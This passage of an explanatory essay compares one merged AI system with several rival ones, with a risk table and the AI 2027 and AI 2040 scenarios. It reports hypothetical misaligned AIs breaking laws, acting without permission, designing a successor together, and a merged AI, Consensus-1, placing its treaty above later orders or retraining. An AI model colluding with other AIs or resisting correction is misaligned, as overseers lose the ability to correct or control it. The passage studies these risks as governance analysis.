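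The argument for a single system, by contrast, is that rivals race each other. In the follow-up scenario, each developer fears being left behind, so it releases powerful AIs early and hesitates to slow down for safety. Rival AIs can also draw their countries into war. A single system would have no rivals to race or fight, and its overseers could focus on it instead of on dozens of systems.

Comparing one merged AI system with five separate ones shows where the two sides disagree. The comparison assumes that each system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned and that the five systems' faults are independent.

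| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | One merged system | Five separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system is enough | 10% | 41% |
| Most of the systems must be misaligned | 10% | 0.9% |

Whether someone prefers one merged system or five separate ones depends on whether they think four good AIs could contain a bad one, or that it could, for example, release a plague the others can't stop. In the follow-up scenario, aligned AIs have the advantage of truth and human support, while misaligned ones can break laws, act without permission and choose the kinds of attack that are hardest to defend against. If the five systems share training methods and therefore faults, both figures in the last column move towards 10 per cent, and it matters less whether they merge.

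The calculation treats the merged system's goals as a new random draw, but a successor gets its goals from the AIs that design it. When both designers are misaligned, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*, nobody bargains for people, and they die. When one designer is aligned, people keep the Earth, and DeepCent-2 asks for little in return because it doesn't care much about the planet. In the follow-up scenario, humanity also survives but permanently loses three-quarters of space. A merger can therefore be disastrous or tolerable for people, depending on which AIs exist when the deal is made.

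The merger is very hard to undo in either case. Consensus-1 puts its treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it, since a successor that one party could change would not bind the other. This lets the AIs trust the merger, but it also stops people from correcting a mistake in it.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now recommends keeping AI systems separate for as long as their goals are uncertain. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040, and companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. The two countries would each regulate their own companies and inspect the other's, with no single global regulator. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called a monopoly or near-monopoly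 on AI terrible because a few chief executives or one president would control armies of geniuses. The group gives something like this plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

The plan keeps power divided only for a time. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AIs from different companies and countries first spend years in guarded data centres, working on alignment and watching one another. Each country or company then gives its own values to its AIs, and Alexander expects the AIs to settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways people can't follow. Around 2040, if everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy.
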